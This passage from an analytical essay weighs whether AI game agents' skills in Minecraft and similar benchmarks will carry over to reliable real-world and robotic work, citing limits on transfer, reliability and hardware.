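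With AutoPILOT, GPT-6.1 Sol's coding skill carried over to another game once the model could turn that game into a coding problem. How far this transfer extends depends on how easily the world can be described in code, and a shirt in a washing machine is hard to describe that way. Xie and colleagues found a similar limit in Minecraft, where automation built for one family of tasks lost most of its advantage on another.

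Weak learning during play is the harder problem to fix. On the LiveCraft stage where players look for the stronghold, three of the four agents earned half the points by making and throwing Eyes of Ender, but none found it. Searching requires an agent to remember where it has been and reason from that, and SIMA 2 had the same weakness in ASKA. Agents also tend to give up early. Xie and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the median run of GPT-6 Astra lasted 33 minutes of the six hours allowed. Developers can probably fix that by making the agent continue, but the extra time helps only if the agent learns from it. The builders of Lumine 2, the best game agent, agree with the sceptics on this point, and Zou sees the same limit in their agent.

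Another objection applies to tests in general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, it would mean a delay of only about 18 months at the current software pace. But Naam finds that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The SIMA tests are much tidier than OpenAI's research, so an agent could score well on them long before it is useful to someone who wants a companion to play with.

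Reliability matters most once the agent leaves the game. A Minecraft character comes back to life after a fatal mistake, but a robot that drops one plate in twenty is too unreliable to be useful. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that time horizons shrink considerably when a task demands more than 50% success, and that tasks of the same length can differ hugely in difficulty. The best systems of the time completed only a little over 40% of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, which took people a median of less than two minutes, while other models were handling software tasks of an hour or more.

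Physical work also depends on hardware and data, which better models can't supply by themselves. Marcus and Brundage agreed to leave tasks such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen out of their bet, because they didn't want the outcome to hinge on "unpredictable advances in hardware" and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. METR notes that developers can improve quickly on benchmarks because the tasks are cheap to run and score. Kitchen tasks cost more to run and score, partly because someone has to judge whether the result is clean enough.

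Optimists reply that a robot needs much less physical practice if it starts with a good general model. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 supports this view, since it needed only a few hours of data to adapt to a new robot. But it still failed about a quarter of the time on the robot it adapted to best. The 2029 date in the table above requires robots to improve as fast as software has for nine doublings in a row. No published series of robot results is long enough to show whether they have doubled even twice at that pace.
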